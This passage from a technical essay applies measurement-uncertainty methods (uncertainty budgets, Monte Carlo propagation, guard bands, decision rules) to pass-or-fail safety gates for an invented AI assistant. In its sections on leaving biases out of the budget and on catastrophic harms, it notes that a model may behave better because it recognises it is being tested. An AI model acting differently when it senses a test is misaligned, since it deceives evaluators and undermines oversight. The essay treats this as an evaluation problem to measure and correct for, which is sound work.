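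The five contributions add up to 3.0 points, but the combined standard uncertainty is only 1.63 points because it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the largest ones more weight. A coverage factor of 2 gives an expanded uncertainty of 3.3 points, so the result is 2.2% ± 3.3 points, or −1.0% to 5.5%. The lower end is impossible because a rate cannot be negative, but Monte Carlo propagation can fix this.

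Sampling accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. Halving its contribution would reduce the total uncertainty to 1.17 points, while halving any other contribution would leave it above 1.5. However, halving the sampling contribution requires four times as many scenario families, so the developer should compare the resources each improvement needs with how much it reduces the total.

| Improvement (invented example) | Work | Combined u afterwards |
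|---|---|---|
| Have reviewers read every flagged answer, and suppose they confirm ten | 15 labels | 1.29 points |
| Add 50 new families of ten prompts | 500 new prompts | 1.34 points |
| Measure the share of sensitive prompts in an earlier version's logs | 1,000 prompts to sort | 1.50 points |
| Check more harmless answers, up to 3,000 | 2,700 labels | 1.52 points |
| Check more harmful answers, up to 400 | 300 labels | 1.63 points |

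Having reviewers label the 15 flagged answers would reduce the uncertainty most for the effort involved. It removes the specificity row from the budget. It also lowers the sampling contribution from 1.31 to 1.07 points, because the number of false flags, which varies by chance from test to test, no longer affects the result. The lower figure assumes that confirmed answers cluster within families as much as flagged ones did. The review may also change the estimate, which would rise to 3.1% if the reviewers confirmed 14 answers instead of ten.

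Reading the flagged answers, adding the new families and sorting the logs would together reduce the total to about 0.8 points. New prompts alone could not reduce it below 0.96 points, the combined uncertainty from the other four rows.

### Correlated components

The 1.63 is based on the assumption that the five inputs are unrelated. JCGM warns against leaving out a source of uncertainty or a dependency between inputs without good reason.

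Correlations can raise or lower the combined uncertainty. Suppose the developer had based both allowances on logs from the same earlier version. If that version had unusual users, both allowances could be wrong in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between them would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.65 to the sum of squares and raise the combined uncertainty to 1.69 points. Suppose instead that the developer had measured the grader's specificity on the 500 test answers themselves. A chance excess of false flags would raise the flagged rate and lower the measured specificity, and these errors partly cancel in the correction formula. A correlation of −0.3 between them would lower the combined uncertainty to 1.47 points.

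Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, give a formula for the cost of ignoring correlations. They study a compliance score that combines measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness, all calculated from the same test data. The ratio of the true variance to the variance under independence is

1 + (p − 1)ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is a weighted average of the correlations and p is the effective number of components. When all the contributions pull the result in the same direction, p equals the number of components if they are the same size, and 1 if a single one accounts for everything. For the invented budget, p is the square of 3.0 divided by the square of 1.63, or about 3.4. An average correlation of just 0.1 between the contributions would therefore raise the combined uncertainty from 1.63 to 1.81 points.

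Sokolov and colleagues estimated the correlations with a paired bootstrap. They resampled the rows of the test data with replacement, calculated all three measures on the same sample, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how the measures vary together. They then compared three ways of stating the uncertainty at a nominal 95% level, using simulations with known true values in nine scenarios of 100 to 800 rows each.

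| Method | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Joint region for the three measures | 92.7% to 95.2% |
| Paired interval for the combined score | 94.1% to 97.1% |
| Interval for the combined score, assuming independence | 80.2% to 99.8% |

Assuming independence made the interval too narrow when the correlations were positive and wider than necessary when they were negative, so testers can't rely on that assumption to be cautious.

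On real data, assuming independence changed the width of the interval by at most about 3% for a credit-scoring model. For a score that multiplied the results of two models tested on the same 300 loan applicants, the correlation was 0.71, and assuming independence made the interval 24% too narrow. Sokolov and colleagues also simulated an agent with one check before each action and another after it. The two checks read overlapping evidence, and their scores had a correlation of 0.31. The combined score was 0.808, with an interval of 0.768 to 0.847, or 0.773 to 0.843 if the checks are assumed to be independent. A threshold of 0.77 falls within the first interval but below the second.

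These tests used small statistical classifiers and were not safety tests of a language model, so the invented developer can't use the 3% and 24% to estimate its own correlations. But the formula is general, and the paired bootstrap is easy to copy. A developer who combines a harmful-answer rate and an unnecessary-refusal rate into one score could resample whole scenario families and recalculate both rates each time.

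When a score uses only the worst component, correlations have no effect on it as long as one component is clearly the worst. When two are nearly tied, neither the usual formula nor the ordinary bootstrap is reliable. In one such case, the bootstrap interval was 27% narrower than the formula's, and there was no way to tell which was right. A gate on the worst category of harm can easily have this problem, and Sokolov and colleagues recommend looking at the separate intervals instead.

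### Monte Carlo propagation

The GUM's basic method approximates the measurement equation with a straight line near the estimate and the distribution of the result with a bell curve. For the invented assistant, that curve is centred on 2.2% with a standard deviation of 1.63 points, so it puts about 8% of its probability on negative failure rates, which are impossible. A noticeable share falls below zero whenever the estimate is less than about two standard uncertainties above zero, which is common for systems that rarely fail.

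The method can also fail when the equation is nonlinear. JCGM (2025) explains that nonlinear equations inevitably produce lopsided distributions, whose mean may lie well away from the most probable value. This issue prompted a 2026 amendment to the GUM, which *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)* (Bich and Pennecchi, 2025) describes as the first in thirty years. The invented assistant's equation is almost linear because its grader is good. For a grader that barely distinguishes harmful from harmless answers, se + sp − 1 might be 0.14, with a standard uncertainty of 0.04. Dividing by 0.10 instead of 0.14 raises the corrected rate by 40%, while dividing by 0.18 lowers it by only 22%.

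Monte Carlo propagation replaces the straight line and the bell curve with simulation:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input. For the invented assistant, beta distributions suit the flagged rate and the grader's two accuracy figures, because they stay between 0 and 100%, and flat distributions suit the two allowances.
2. Draw one random value for each input.
3. Put the values into the measurement equation and record the result.
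4. Repeat this perhaps a million times.
5. Sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the coverage interval, and their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty.

One draw might have a flagged rate of 3.9%, a specificity of 99.2%, a sensitivity of 88%, an environment error of +0.2 points and a mix error of −0.4 points. The equation gives 3.3% for this draw. To check that there are enough draws, the tester can rerun the simulation with new random numbers and see whether the last reported digit of either end of the interval changes.

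Simulation can still produce negative rates. Another draw might combine a flagged rate of 1.4% with a specificity of 98.2%, meaning 1.8% of harmless answers get flagged. Because nearly all answers are harmless, the implied false flags would outnumber all the flags, and the equation would give a negative rate. About 7% of the draws for the invented assistant are negative. These combinations can't occur, so the developer can discard them. The remaining draws give an interval of roughly 0.2% to 5.8% and a mean of 2.5%. A full Bayesian model would rule out such combinations from the start.

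| 95% interval for the invented assistant | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| GUM's basic method, with a factor of 2 | −1.0% | 5.5% |
| Monte Carlo, without the impossible draws | 0.2% | 5.8% |

JCGM treats the Monte Carlo result as the reference for checking the basic method, and accepts the basic method if the two agree to the accuracy the tester needs. Here they clearly disagree at the lower end, and they differ by 0.3 points at the upper end, which matters more for a limit on harmful answers. The developer should report the Monte Carlo interval, but the table of contributions is still better for deciding what to improve, because a simulated total doesn't show where the uncertainty came from.

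### Total Evaluation Error

The hypothetical developer can check its grader against human labels. Many evaluators don't have such labels, and they report an error bar that covers only the sample of items, as if any other grader would have given the same result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested how much such an error bar leaves out, using a framework called Total Evaluation Error that splits the variation in scores by source.

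In the April 2026 version of the study, three language models graded 141 items as safe or unsafe. Each item was an AI system's answer to a prompt from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Each grader judged each item eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three randomness settings, for a total of 50,760 calls. The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from graders disagreeing about particular items. For example, one grader might be stricter than another on an answer about self-harm but more lenient on an answer about weapons. Another 28% was leftover noise, including differences between repeats, and 18% came from differences between items.

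Messing then treated each of the 45 combinations of grader, wording and randomness setting as if it were the whole evaluation. The usual 95% interval, based only on the spread between items, contained the average over all combinations 80% of the time. The wider interval from the new framework contained it 93% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader, both intervals did so 93% of the time. The usual interval seems to fail mainly when grading requires judgment.

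The 80% and 93% figures are rough because they come from only 45 combinations (36 and 42 of them, respectively), all with the same items and graders. The target is also an average of three graders' opinions. If all three overlook the same kind of harm, an interval can contain that average and still miss the true rate.

Adding items can make the usual interval less trustworthy, because the interval shrinks while the error from having picked a strict or lenient grader stays the same. In a simulation with deliberately large grader and wording effects, the interval's coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000.

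### Projecting the precision of another design

Once a tester knows the size of each source of variance, it can predict the precision of a test it hasn't run. Educational testers call this a decision study, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, covers it for AI tests. For N items, V wordings, M graders and R repeats, the main terms in Messing's formula for the variance of the overall rate are

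σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × grader)/(NM) + σ²(wording × grader)/(VM) + σ²(noise)/(NVMR).

The variance from each source is divided by the number of separate cases that average it out. A grader's quirks about particular items average out over both items and graders, so their variance is divided by the number of items, N, times the number of graders, M. The variance from the wording isn't divided by N, so adding items won't reduce it.

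In the April version, the overall safe rate was 94.2%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points. The projections for other designs were:

| Change to the design | Projected change in variance | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many items | −38.7% | 1.1 points |
| Five more repeats | Less than 0.1% | 1.4 points |
| One grader instead of three | +106% | 2.0 points |

Doubling the number of items can at most halve the terms that contain N, so a 38.7% drop in variance means that those terms made up about 77% of the original variance.

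A later version of the paper gives different advice. It adds a term for how strict each grader is overall, σ²(grader)/M, which is the largest source of variance in the overall rate, at 43.8%. Disagreement about particular items accounts for another 16.7%. On this analysis, adding graders helps more than adding items. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard uncertainty at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three graders would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

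The two versions differ on whether the result should hold for graders other than those in the test. If it should, differences in strictness are part of the uncertainty, but three graders are very few for estimating how much graders in general differ. The advice against adding repeats is the same in both versions and is safer to rely on.

Better graders may not solve the problem. When Messing had nine models grade the same 24 items, disagreement about particular items made up 60.6% of the variance among three leading commercial models, compared with 23.8% among the original three.

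A tester can run a pilot before choosing a full design. Messing suggests that 30 items with two wordings and three repeats, or 180 calls for under a dollar, are enough to show which source contributes the most variance. But measuring disagreement between graders requires at least two graders. In a trial on political texts, a larger pilot ranked the sources correctly but underestimated the full design's variance by about a quarter for one of two scoring methods. A pilot's projections are therefore better for choosing a design than for stating its final error bar.

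The hypothetical developer should not add a row to its budget for the choice of grader. Its correction is already based on a comparison of this grader with human reviewers, and the specificity and sensitivity rows include the uncertainty of that comparison, so another row would count it twice. A separate row for variation between repeated answers would also count uncertainty twice, because the sampling row already includes that variation.

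### Whether judged components give false precision

Two rows of the budget are based on judgment, so a critic could object that "1.63" is more precise than anyone can justify. For example, the developer chose ±1.0 point for the mix of real use, but another careful person could have chosen ±0.5 or ±2.0.

Recalculating the budget shows how much the two judged rows matter. Without them, the combined uncertainty would be 1.46 points. With both allowances at half their size it would be 1.50, and at twice their size 2.06. Leaving the rows out because less is known about them would mean reporting the smallest of these figures.

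The critic is right that the second decimal, though useful while calculating, doesn't belong in the published result. The developer should report 1.6 points, with the range that other reasonable allowances would produce. If the rows estimated by judgment made up most of the variance instead of a fifth, the developer should describe the whole total as a judgment.

JCGM calls the evaluation of uncertainty "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one". Metrologists disagree about what the resulting number means. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object that JCGM's 2023 definition, doubt about a true value, turns a mathematical quantity into a psychological one. They would rather broaden the original 1993 definition, which refers to the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. Components estimated by judgment are legitimate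 under both definitions, since the 1993 guide already allowed distributions based on experience.

### What to leave out of the total

A source of uncertainty belongs in the budget if the developer can give a defensible range for its effect on the defined quantity. Several sources in the invented example don't meet this condition.

An uncertainty budget should not combine results from different metrics, because they measure different quantities. Graders can also disagree too much for their results to be combined. Messing had three models choose the more conservative of two political texts. One model chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, another 22% to 34%, and the third 55% to 71%. Messing excluded this case from the comparison of intervals because the 34% average combined incompatible answers, and the remedy was to find out what was wrong with the scoring.

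Vagueness within the chosen definition, by contrast, can have its own row in the budget. For example, if trained reviewers apply the same written policy and still disagree on borderline answers, the row can record the resulting spread in the rate. Mari and colleagues criticise the 2023 definition of uncertainty partly because it doesn't fit quantities with this kind of vagueness.

Biases of unknown size should also stay out of the budget. The developer has no data yet on how the assistant's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, so a row of ±1.0 point would be a guess. The developer should name the bias next to the total and state how large it would have to be to matter. For the corrected rate of 2.2% to reach 5%, the assistant would have to be about 2.2 times as harmful in real use as in the test, assuming no other errors. Once the developer has run its prompts with and without signs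 of a test, it can correct for the difference and add a row for the remaining uncertainty.

No row in the budget can account for types of use that nobody tested, such as long conversations, so the developer has to report those gaps separately. Messing makes the same point about a toxicity test that includes no coded hate speech. Such a test could give a very precise rate for only part of the problem.

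## Deciding whether a result passes the gate

The invented chat assistant has a measured harmful-answer rate of 2.2%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.63 percentage points from its uncertainty budget. The limit is 5%. Whether the assistant passes depends on the decision rule, which sets out how to account for uncertainty, and reasonable rules give different answers.

### Conformance probability

Most rules start from the conformance probability, the chance that the true rate is on the permitted side of the gate. For an upper limit, the formula from OIML's guide, used earlier for the risk score of 0.18, is

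Φ((limit − estimate)/u).

An estimate at the limit gives 50%, an estimate 1.645 standard uncertainties below it gives 95%, and an estimate two below it gives 97.7%. For a lower limit, such as the minimum share of attacks a filter must block, the fraction is (estimate − limit)/u.

One of OIML's examples is a Zener diode, an electronic component that lets current flow backwards once the voltage reaches a certain level. This breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. A laboratory measures −5.47 volts, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts. The measurement is 0.07 volts, or 1.4 standard uncertainties, below the limit, so the probability that the diode meets the limit is Φ(1.4), or 92%. If the laboratory passes the diode, there is an 8% chance that it is faulty.

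For the assistant, the distance is (5 − 2.247)/1.63, or 1.69 standard uncertainties (2.247% is the estimate before rounding), and the conformance probability is 95.4%. The assistant's 95% interval still extended past the gate, to 5.5%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. Requiring the whole error bar to lie below the gate therefore means requiring a conformance probability of 97.5%, which is stricter than the "95%" suggests.

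### The decision rules

Under simple acceptance, a system passes if its measured value is within the limit. For a result at the limit, this rule can be wrong up to half the time, because half of a bell curve centred on the limit lies above it. The risk falls as the measured value moves further below the limit, at a rate that depends on the standard uncertainty, u.

Some customers ask laboratories to ignore measurement uncertainty and offer to accept the risk. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body for laboratories, explains that this doesn't work because the customer can't know how much risk they are accepting. Suppose a quantity must lie between −1 and 1, and the measured value is 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If it is 2, the probability that the item conforms is 37%, and if it is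 10, the probability is 8%. Simple acceptance, which passes any item whose measured value is within the limits, passes it in all three cases.

Laboratories can still use simple acceptance if they also cap the uncertainty. OIML describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that limits the expanded uncertainty to a third of the largest permitted error. If the developer of the invented assistant applied that ratio to its 5% limit, the cap would be 1.7 points. The assistant's expanded uncertainty is 3.3 points, so the developer could not use simple acceptance.

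Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit, which is the limit that the measured value has to meet, to the safe side of the gate:

acceptance limit = limit − k × u.

The distance k × u is the guard band. A k of 1.645 keeps the risk of a false pass to at most 5%, and a k of 2.33 keeps it to at most 1%. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, uses a k of 2 by default. A result at the acceptance limit for a k of 2 has a conformance probability of Φ(2), or 97.7%, so its risk of a false pass is 2.3%, and lower results carry less risk.

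These factors assume that the tester knows u well. In an example about a banned growth hormone in livestock, OIML uses a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.645 because the laboratory estimated its uncertainty from only ten samples. An AI evaluation with only a few expensive tasks would need a similar increase.

Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit the other way, so that a system fails only if there is clear evidence that it exceeds the limit. OIML's example is a police radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket need a reading of at least 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 103 km/h gets no ticket, even though there is a 93% chance that they broke the limit. Guarded rejection is reasonable when the result leads to a punishment, because punishing an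 innocent driver is worse than letting off someone who drove slightly too fast.

A three-way rule adds an outcome for unclear cases. In UKAS's version of the diode example, the laboratory accepts a diode if the conformance probability is at least 95%, rejects it if the probability is 90% or lower, and otherwise sets it aside as undetermined. The diode at 92% is undetermined, so the laboratory could measure it again more precisely.

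The third outcome is only useful if the rule also covers what happens next. ISO's *Statistical methods*, a standard on checking conformity, allows for inconclusive results but gives no rules for acting on them. A developer therefore has to write down in advance which extra tests it will run, how it will combine them with the original results, and what it will do if the result is still inconclusive. If systems with inconclusive results go ahead by default, the effective requirement is 90% rather than 95%.

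### The verdict on the invented assistant

The table applies four rules to the assistant's 2.2%. The last three columns show how often a system with a given true rate would pass, assuming u stays at 1.63 points and measurement errors follow a bell curve.

| Rule (invented example) | Acceptance limit | Assistant at 2.2% | True rate 2% | True rate 4% | True rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 5.0% | Passes | 97% | 73% | 27% |
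| Guarded acceptance, 95% | 2.3% | Passes narrowly | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| Guarded acceptance, two standard uncertainties | 1.7% | Fails | 44% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Guarded rejection, 95% | 7.7% | Passes | Over 99.9% | 99% | 85% |

With u held at 1.63 points, simple acceptance would allow up to 27 flagged answers, the 95% rule would allow 15, and the two-uncertainty rule would allow 12. The assistant had 15, so one more would have made it fail the 95% rule.

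The narrow pass also depends on how the developer does the calculation. Removing the 8.4% of the bell curve that lies below zero lowers the conformance probability from 95.4% to (95.4 − 8.4)/(100 − 8.4), or about 95.0%. The Monte Carlo distribution has a longer upper tail, which lowers the probability to about 94%, and the assistant fails. The developer could also calculate u for a system exactly at the limit, as in the certification test by Feng and colleagues. Results for such a system vary more, so u rises to about 2.0 points, the acceptance limit drops to 1.7%, and the assistant fails again.

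All of these methods are defensible, so a developer who chooses among them after seeing the result can choose whether it passes. The developer therefore has to fix the rule before testing, including the required probability, the method for calculating u and the treatment of unclear cases. OIML also describes normal practice as applying a rule that the parties have already established and stated.

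If the developer had committed to the three-way rule and the simulation, the assistant would need more testing because its conformance probability is 94%. The easiest extra test is to have reviewers read the 15 flagged answers. If they confirmed ten, u would fall to 1.29 points, which would raise the conformance probability to 98%. The assistant would then pass even the two-uncertainty rule, whose acceptance limit would be 2.4%. If they confirmed 14, the estimate would rise to 3.1% and the assistant would fail both guarded rules.

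### Who should bear the doubt

Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* reports that the 2017 version of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, recognises that no single rule can cover every kind of pass-or-fail statement. The choice of rule depends partly on who should lose out when a result is unclear.

OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) points out that a rule limiting false passes favours an instrument's users, while a rule limiting false alarms favours its manufacturer. The same test can't favour both. When authorities approve a new type of instrument, they use only guard bands that make the test stricter. Releasing an AI model is a similar decision, because a single verdict covers everyone who will use the model.

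There is a good case for counting uncertainty against the developer at a gate on harmful answers. The developer decides how much to test and can reduce the uncertainty by testing more. Users can do neither, and they or other people suffer most of the harm from a false pass.

At a capability gate, the guard band should also lie below the gate, so that a model gets the stronger safeguards unless the test clearly shows that it doesn't need them. In the earlier case of four successes in 20 attempts, with a threshold of 25%, simple acceptance treats the agent as below the threshold. But if every success rate was equally likely before the test, the probability that the agent's true rate is below 25% is only 63%. A rule requiring 95% probability would allow at most one success in 20 attempts. This calculation also assumes that the testers brought out the agent's full ability. If they may not have,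 the probability that its true rate is below 25% is lower.

Guarded rejection is appropriate when the result will be used against someone. A regulator that wants to fine a developer for exceeding the 5% limit should need clear evidence of a breach, just as the police officer with the radar does. With the assistant's uncertainty and a 95% rule, the measured rate would have to be at least 7.7%. The regulator could still open an inquiry at a lower rate, because an unfounded inquiry does less damage than an unfounded fine.

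A measured rate between 2.3% and 7.7% would therefore be too high for the developer to show compliance and too low for the regulator to show a breach. That range is wider than the distance from zero to the limit, which suggests the test is too imprecise for the gate.

### Setting the guard band from the costs

Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, distinguish between evaluating uncertainty, which is a technical task, and choosing a decision rule, which is a business decision about costs. A simple calculation connects the two. Let p be the conformance probability, F the cost of a false pass and A the cost of a false alarm. Passing the system has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and failing it has an expected cost of p × A. Passing is cheaper when

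p > F/(F + A).

If a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should pass only if p is above 19/20, or 95%.

| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false alarm | Required probability | k | Acceptance limit for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 4 times | 80% | 0.84 | 3.6% |
| 9 times | 90% | 1.28 | 2.9% |
| 19 times | 95% | 1.645 | 2.3% |
| 99 times | 99% | 2.33 | 1.2% |
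| 999 times | 99.9% | 3.09 | Below zero, so nothing can pass |

Simple acceptance therefore makes sense only for someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad. The ISO 14253-1 default corresponds to treating one mistake as about 43 times as bad as the other.

The ratio depends heavily on whose losses are counted. A false alarm delays the developer's launch, while much of the harm from a false pass falls on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses might set the ratio at 4, and the assistant would pass easily, but including the harm to users might raise the ratio to 99, and the assistant would fail. Choosing the rule is a business decision only when the business bears the losses from both kinds of error. Otherwise, someone without a stake in the launch should set the ratio, and the developer should publish it.

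The calculation also treats every false pass as equally harmful, although a true rate of 5.1% does far less harm than one of 15%. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010), a handbook on equipment testing, instead averages the cost of each kind of mistake over the possible sizes of the error. It then multiplies each average by how often that mistake occurs, adds the two results, and adjusts the guard band to minimize the total. The invented developer could do something similar with its Monte Carlo simulation by assigning a level of harm to every simulated rate above 5%.

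### One system or many

The assistant's conformance probability of 95.4% means that, if it passes, there is a 4.6% chance that it is over the limit. Metrologists call this the specific risk, because it concerns one particular item. The global risk concerns everything that goes through the gate. It is the probability that an item picked at random before testing is over the limit and passes anyway. (There is a matching global risk for false alarms.)

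OIML illustrates global risk with a factory that makes precision resistors, 10% of which don't meet their specification. The factory inspects them with a guard band of half a standard uncertainty at each end of the permitted range. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass, and one of those is faulty. The inspection lowers the share of faulty resistors among those sold from 10% to about 1%, but the factory throws away seven good resistors along with the nine faulty ones it catches.

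The global risk depends on what share of the items tested are over the limit. Suppose an evaluator applies simple acceptance to 1,000 AI systems, using the assistant's 5% limit and its uncertainty of 1.63 points. Each system has a true rate of either 2% or 6%. If 100 systems are at 6%, about 27 of them pass, along with about 870 of the 900 at 2%, so about 3% of the systems that pass are over the limit. If 500 are at 6%, about 135 of them pass, along with about 484 of the 500 at 2%, so about 22% of the systems that pass are over the limit.

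NASA calls the share of false passes among passed items the conditional risk, and notes that it is always higher than the unconditional risk, which is their share of all items tested. In the second case, the unconditional risk is 13.5%. An evaluator who reports a false-pass rate should specify which one it is, since the public mostly encounters systems that passed.

A regulator choosing a rule for a whole industry needs the global risk, while a developer deciding on one model needs the specific risk. Information about earlier systems can also help estimate the specific risk. If the earlier systems' values and the measurement error both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the earlier systems' mean and the measured value, with each weighted by 1 divided by its squared uncertainty.

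Suppose the true rates of the developer's earlier assistants averaged 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combining this with the measured 2.2% gives an estimate of 2.7%, a standard uncertainty of 1.1 points and a conformance probability of 98%. If the earlier assistants had averaged 6% instead, the same test result would give an estimate of 4.3% and a conformance probability of only 74%.

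NASA says that the probability that an item was good before the test often affects the risk more than any other variable, and it calls methods that ignore this probability deficient. That makes sense for equipment that comes from the same production line for years. OIML's method for using records of earlier items assumes a stable process without drift, which doesn't describe AI development well. A new model may be trained differently from the last one, and OpenAI's data showed that the rates of many behaviours changed considerably between releases.

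The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses which earlier systems count as similar. A sensible compromise is to require the assistant to pass on its own test results, however well earlier systems did, and to treat earlier failures as a reason to require more evidence.

### Objections to guard bands

A guard band can keep acceptable systems off the market. Under the 95% rule, a system with a true rate of 2%, well under half the limit, would fail 42% of the time. NASA makes this objection to fixed guard bands of two standard uncertainties. In one of its examples, 95% of the items are good before the test, and the measurement uncertainty is half the spread between items. With the fixed guard band, 34% of all items are good but rejected. If the organisation could tolerate falsely accepting 1% of items, a guard band of 0.26 standard uncertainties would be enough, and false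 rejections would drop to 6%.

The small guard band works there because few items are bad. For a new AI system, the equivalent of that 95% may be unknown, so a developer can't just copy the 0.26. But the example shows that two standard uncertainties is a convention, and an organisation with good records and a clear view of the costs may have reasons to choose a different width.

The other remedy is to reduce the measurement uncertainty, u. If the developer of the assistant reduced u to 0.8 points, the acceptance limit under the 95% rule would rise from 2.3% to 3.7%, and a system with a true rate of 2% would pass 98% of the time. *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the same incentive for suppliers of calibration weights. With a guard band, fewer of a supplier's good weights fail when the measurement uncertainty is lower.

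Under simple acceptance, a noisier test makes a system over the limit more likely to pass. A system with a true rate of 6% would pass 11% of the time if u is 0.8 points, 27% if u is 1.63 points and 37% if u is 3 points. A developer that suspects its system is over the limit would therefore have a reason to run a small, noisy test. Under the 95% rule, such a system would have at most a 5% chance of passing, however noisy the test, provided the developer states u correctly.

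That condition matters because a guard band also gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty. If the assistant's developer claimed a u of 0.8 points when the true value was 1.63, a system exactly at the limit would pass 21% of the time instead of 5%. Guarded acceptance therefore works best when someone outside the company can check the uncertainty budget.

Another objection is that the gate may already include a margin. OIML notes that many legal limits for measuring instruments were set with the likely measurement uncertainty in mind, and recommends documenting this so that nobody allows for it twice. Suppose the invented developer considered 7% the highest acceptable rate and set the gate at 5% to leave room for measurement error. The 95% rule should then use 7%, which gives an acceptance limit of 4.3% instead of 2.3%.

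The developer would need to show that this was the reason for the lower figure. UKAS does not accept a statement that a standard already accounts for uncertainty unless it explains how, for example by giving the maximum uncertainty that the limit assumes. A margin that exists for another purpose, such as changes after the test, can't also cover measurement error. If the gate's text doesn't explain the margin, it is safer to assume that none of it covers measurement error.

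Guard bands are least convincing for catastrophic harms. If a false pass could be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, the formula gives a guard band of about 4.75 standard uncertainties. Nobody can know whether a bell curve is accurate that far from its centre, least of all from 50 scenario families. The larger risks may also be missing from u, such as the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises the test. OIML keeps risks that nobody has analysed separate from measurement uncertainty, so widening the guard band does not account for them.

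A guard band is still useful at such a gate because it prevents an ordinary measurement error from producing a pass. But a pass alone should not justify leaving out safeguards. If safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, the developer can apply them without waiting for a clear result, much as Anthropic did with its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If they are burdensome, the developer needs evidence that doesn't share the test's weaknesses, such as monitoring during a limited release or an attempt by outside experts to bring out the dangerous capability.

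## Repeated tests, selected results and several gates

The 95% rule gives a system exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing, but only if the developer runs one test and accepts its result. In practice, when a system fails, the team adjusts it and tests it again. If five such tests are independent and the system's true rate stays at the limit, the chance that it passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. By the 14th test, that chance exceeds 50%. The problem is far worse under simple acceptance, where a version of the invented chat assistant with a true harmful-answer rate of 6% would pass one test 27% of the time, and at least one of five 79% of the time.

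Real attempts are rarely fully independent. If the hypothetical developer wrote fresh prompts each time but kept the same grader calibration, environment settings and assumptions about real use, all five attempts would share about a third of the variance, and the 23% would fall to about 19%. Rerunning the old prompts would lower the figure further, but only because reruns add little information.

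Pooling the results only partly solves the problem. Suppose the developer runs a second test of the same size after a failure and applies the rule to the combined data. A system at the limit still has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is about 8%.

The simplest solution, called the Bonferroni correction, is to set the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% equally among them. With five attempts, each gets 1%, which lowers the invented assistant's acceptance limit from 2.3% to 1.2%. This works even when the attempts are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

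A developer also needs new prompts after repairing the system. If the developer fixes the assistant's answers to the 15 flagged prompts and reruns the same 500, the measured rate may be near zero even if the assistant handles unseen prompts as badly as before.

### Reporting the best of several results

Trying several standing instructions, graders or model versions and reporting the best score has the same effect. Suppose K versions all have the same true rate and their measurement errors are independent, with a standard uncertainty of u. On average, the best result is too good by

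E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × u,

where each Z is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table applies this to versions of the invented assistant that all have a true rate of 5%. It assumes fresh prompts for each version and uses only the sampling contribution of 1.31 points, since the other errors would be the same for every version.

| Versions tried (invented) | Expected maximum of the Zs | Average best result |
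|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.4% |

Choosing the version with the best score is fine, and will tend to pick a better one if the versions really differ. But it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it. The developer should freeze its choice and then measure that version on prompts not used in the selection.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on maths and law questions. They ran two automatic prompt-search methods on 11 open models, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. Picking the winner and reporting its score on those same questions gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of that gap arises because the reference averages over the shortlist instead of picking one winner. One set of 44 comparisons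 tested whether the search had beaten the default prompt. The winner's score gave the right answer in 21 of them, while a method that repeatedly split the questions, choosing on one part and scoring on the other, was right in 42.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most developers of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, had reported scores above the median for plausible prompts. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

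The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns a capability leaderboard, not a safety gate. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there ahead of the Llama 4 release.

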